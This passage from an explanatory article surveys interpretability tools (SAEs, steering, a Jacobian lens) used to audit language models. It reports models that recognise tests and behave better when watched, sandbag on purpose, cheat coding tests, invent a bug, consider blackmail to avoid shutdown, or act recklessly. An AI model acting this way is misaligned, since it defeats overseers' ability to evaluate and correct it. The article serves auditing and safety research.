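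An SAE helped in one case, a document-trained model that opposed AI regulation. In 16 audits with each method, the auditor found the behaviour once by chatting alone and eight times with the SAE. The SAE's output included features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the auditor asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. But the auditor succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an example of success, and the SAE provided little benefit overall.

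A tool can produce the right evidence without leading the auditor to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic released in 2025, might make somewhat better use of such evidence.

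### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural test of a released model is a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and recent models often recognise tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) notes that models rarely do anything harmful after saying that they are being tested. A low rate of harmful behaviour may therefore be due to the model recognising the test.

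Discarding every answer that mentions a test often leaves too few to estimate how often a model misbehaves. On 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave for its own benefit, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of its answers it said that it was being tested, which leaves fewer than 20. Even with no misbehaviour in 20 answers, the true rate could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The remaining answers can also include cases where the model recognised the test but didn't mention it.

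Anthropic used an SAE to investigate.

1. The researchers trained the SAE on middle-layer activations from a checkpoint saved partway through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They confirmed that it described the activations of other checkpoints about as well.
2. They ran an early checkpoint and the final model on several sets of test scenarios and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
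3. They interpreted the features by reading the texts that activated them and the output tokens they promoted. On two sets of scenarios, the feature with the largest increase stood for fake or suspicious content. Others near the top stood for machine-generated text and for AI safety.
4. They selected 14 vectors that might represent recognition of a test. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences in activations between contrasting prompts, such as one that called the scenario fictional and one that called it real.
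5. They steered the model away from each vector at every token and measured how often it mentioned a test and how often it misbehaved.
6. As a control, they repeated the steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen features.

Steering away from any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. It also raised misbehaviour on the honeypots, which had been at 0%. The rate reached 8% or 9% for the most effective vectors but was between 0% and 5% for most. Steering with the random features caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough to produce the effect. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

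Without steering, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Recognition of the test could therefore account for most of the new model's improvement on the honeypots, but it seems to account for little of the improvement on the sabotage scenarios.

These results are less precise than they look. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand, and too strong a push can damage a model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually comes before such an act. A vector could also combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, so that steering would weaken both. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

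The ideal check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work on test models trained to act differently under evaluation. With such a model, an evaluator could see whether steering brings out the behaviour the model shows outside tests or creates a new one.

### Reading words the model hasn't written

An SAE gives the auditor thousands of features to label. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, instead produces a short list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it to identify the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either at once or later. For layer l they compute

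Jₗ = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(layer l),

where h is the residual stream. This matrix measures how a small change at layer l affects the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average it over 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies and not one context. They then multiply an activation by Jₗ, apply the model's usual final step and list the words with the highest scores. Prosvirnin and colleagues' SafetyAUC, which counts safety words, relies on a similar kind of reading.

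Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where an AI assistant discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", and the researchers removed the directions for these two and similar words, then generated 180 responses. The share in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13, or 7%. In most of the altered responses, the model still refused on ethical grounds. These results support the system card's finding with a different tool.

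The lens has also picked up dishonesty in audits of released models. During testing, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed course and "fake" where it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text mentioned anything deceptive.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined two test models with planted behaviour. In Marks and colleagues' model, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words at the start of its answers, even for an arithmetic question. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared even on ordinary coding requests.

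These results are promising for screening, but the researchers knew the hidden behaviours when they chose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice "reward" among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". The lens also mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues caution that it might miss a well-practised behaviour entirely.

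### Later system cards

In a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Willison, Anthropic explains that it left out the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had identified them as tests so often that the company did not consider the results representative.

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested made it somewhat more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist misuse, but had little effect on other kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The system card offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of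 how it recognises misuse anywhere, in which case suppressing the suspicion removes a real safeguard. Mowshowitz comments that finding out which is right should not be hard. One way would be to check whether the same activations appear when real users attempt misuse.

In the 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, white-box methods found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios, according to hugobowne's notes on the system card in *Evaluation Awareness*. Steering against this recognition increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

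Anthropic also used SAE features to search Mythos Preview's training transcripts for problems. *White-Box Interpretability* (hugobowne) describes an automated system that flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the top 1%. In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled as guilt and shame became active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 recognises tests at significant rates and doesn't always state this in its output. The model also sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goal while its activations indicate that it represents those actions as wrong.

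All these figures come from one developer's tests of its own models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It adds that the evaluators are mostly models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Objections to the evidence

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its representations. A reader commenting on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* cites a finding that simple probes like those used to detect sleeper agents don't generalise to deception that nobody intended.

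Taylor and colleagues point out that the bias could also go the other way, because a real sandbagger that reasons in writing might be easier to catch than Cedar and Oak. The red team trained those models to sandbag directly, so they didn't have to reason about it. The best answer so far is to vary the training, as AuditBench does. Average success across its tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, so a result from one kind of test model is a poor guide to another. The Sonnet 4.5 investigation also partly avoids this objection because nobody had deliberately trained that model to recognise tests.

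AuditBench also raises the question of whether auditors need white-box tools. If a helper model and a large set of varied prompts find more than an SAE does, access to internals may not be worth providing. The sandbagging game is evidence for white-box tools, because the text misled the auditors while the probes pointed to the right model. Black-box tools also can't easily show what a model would do if it didn't recognise the test, except by making the test more realistic. Text completion and prefilling don't use activations, but they require control over the prompt format, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't offer.

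Findings from any of these tools also need to be confirmed by the model's behaviour. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads. After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues ran an SAE on the two sandbagging models and found some suspicious features, including one for admitting possible errors. But in the ordinary Llama model, the most active feature on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. An auditor could easily have taken that as evidence of sandbagging. The notes on Mythos Preview likewise warn that one tool for reading activations may produce fabricated output.

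The usual reply is that an internal signal only has to tell the auditor where to look. In the AI regulation case, auditors got a topic from the SAE and then confirmed the bias with ordinary questions. This works if questions can bring out the behaviour. When they can't, as with Cedar, the auditor has to confirm it with an intervention, and run the same intervention on a model known to be harmless. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning on one example raised the trusted reference model's accuracy by 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks, so a gain of that size would not have been evidence of sandbagging.
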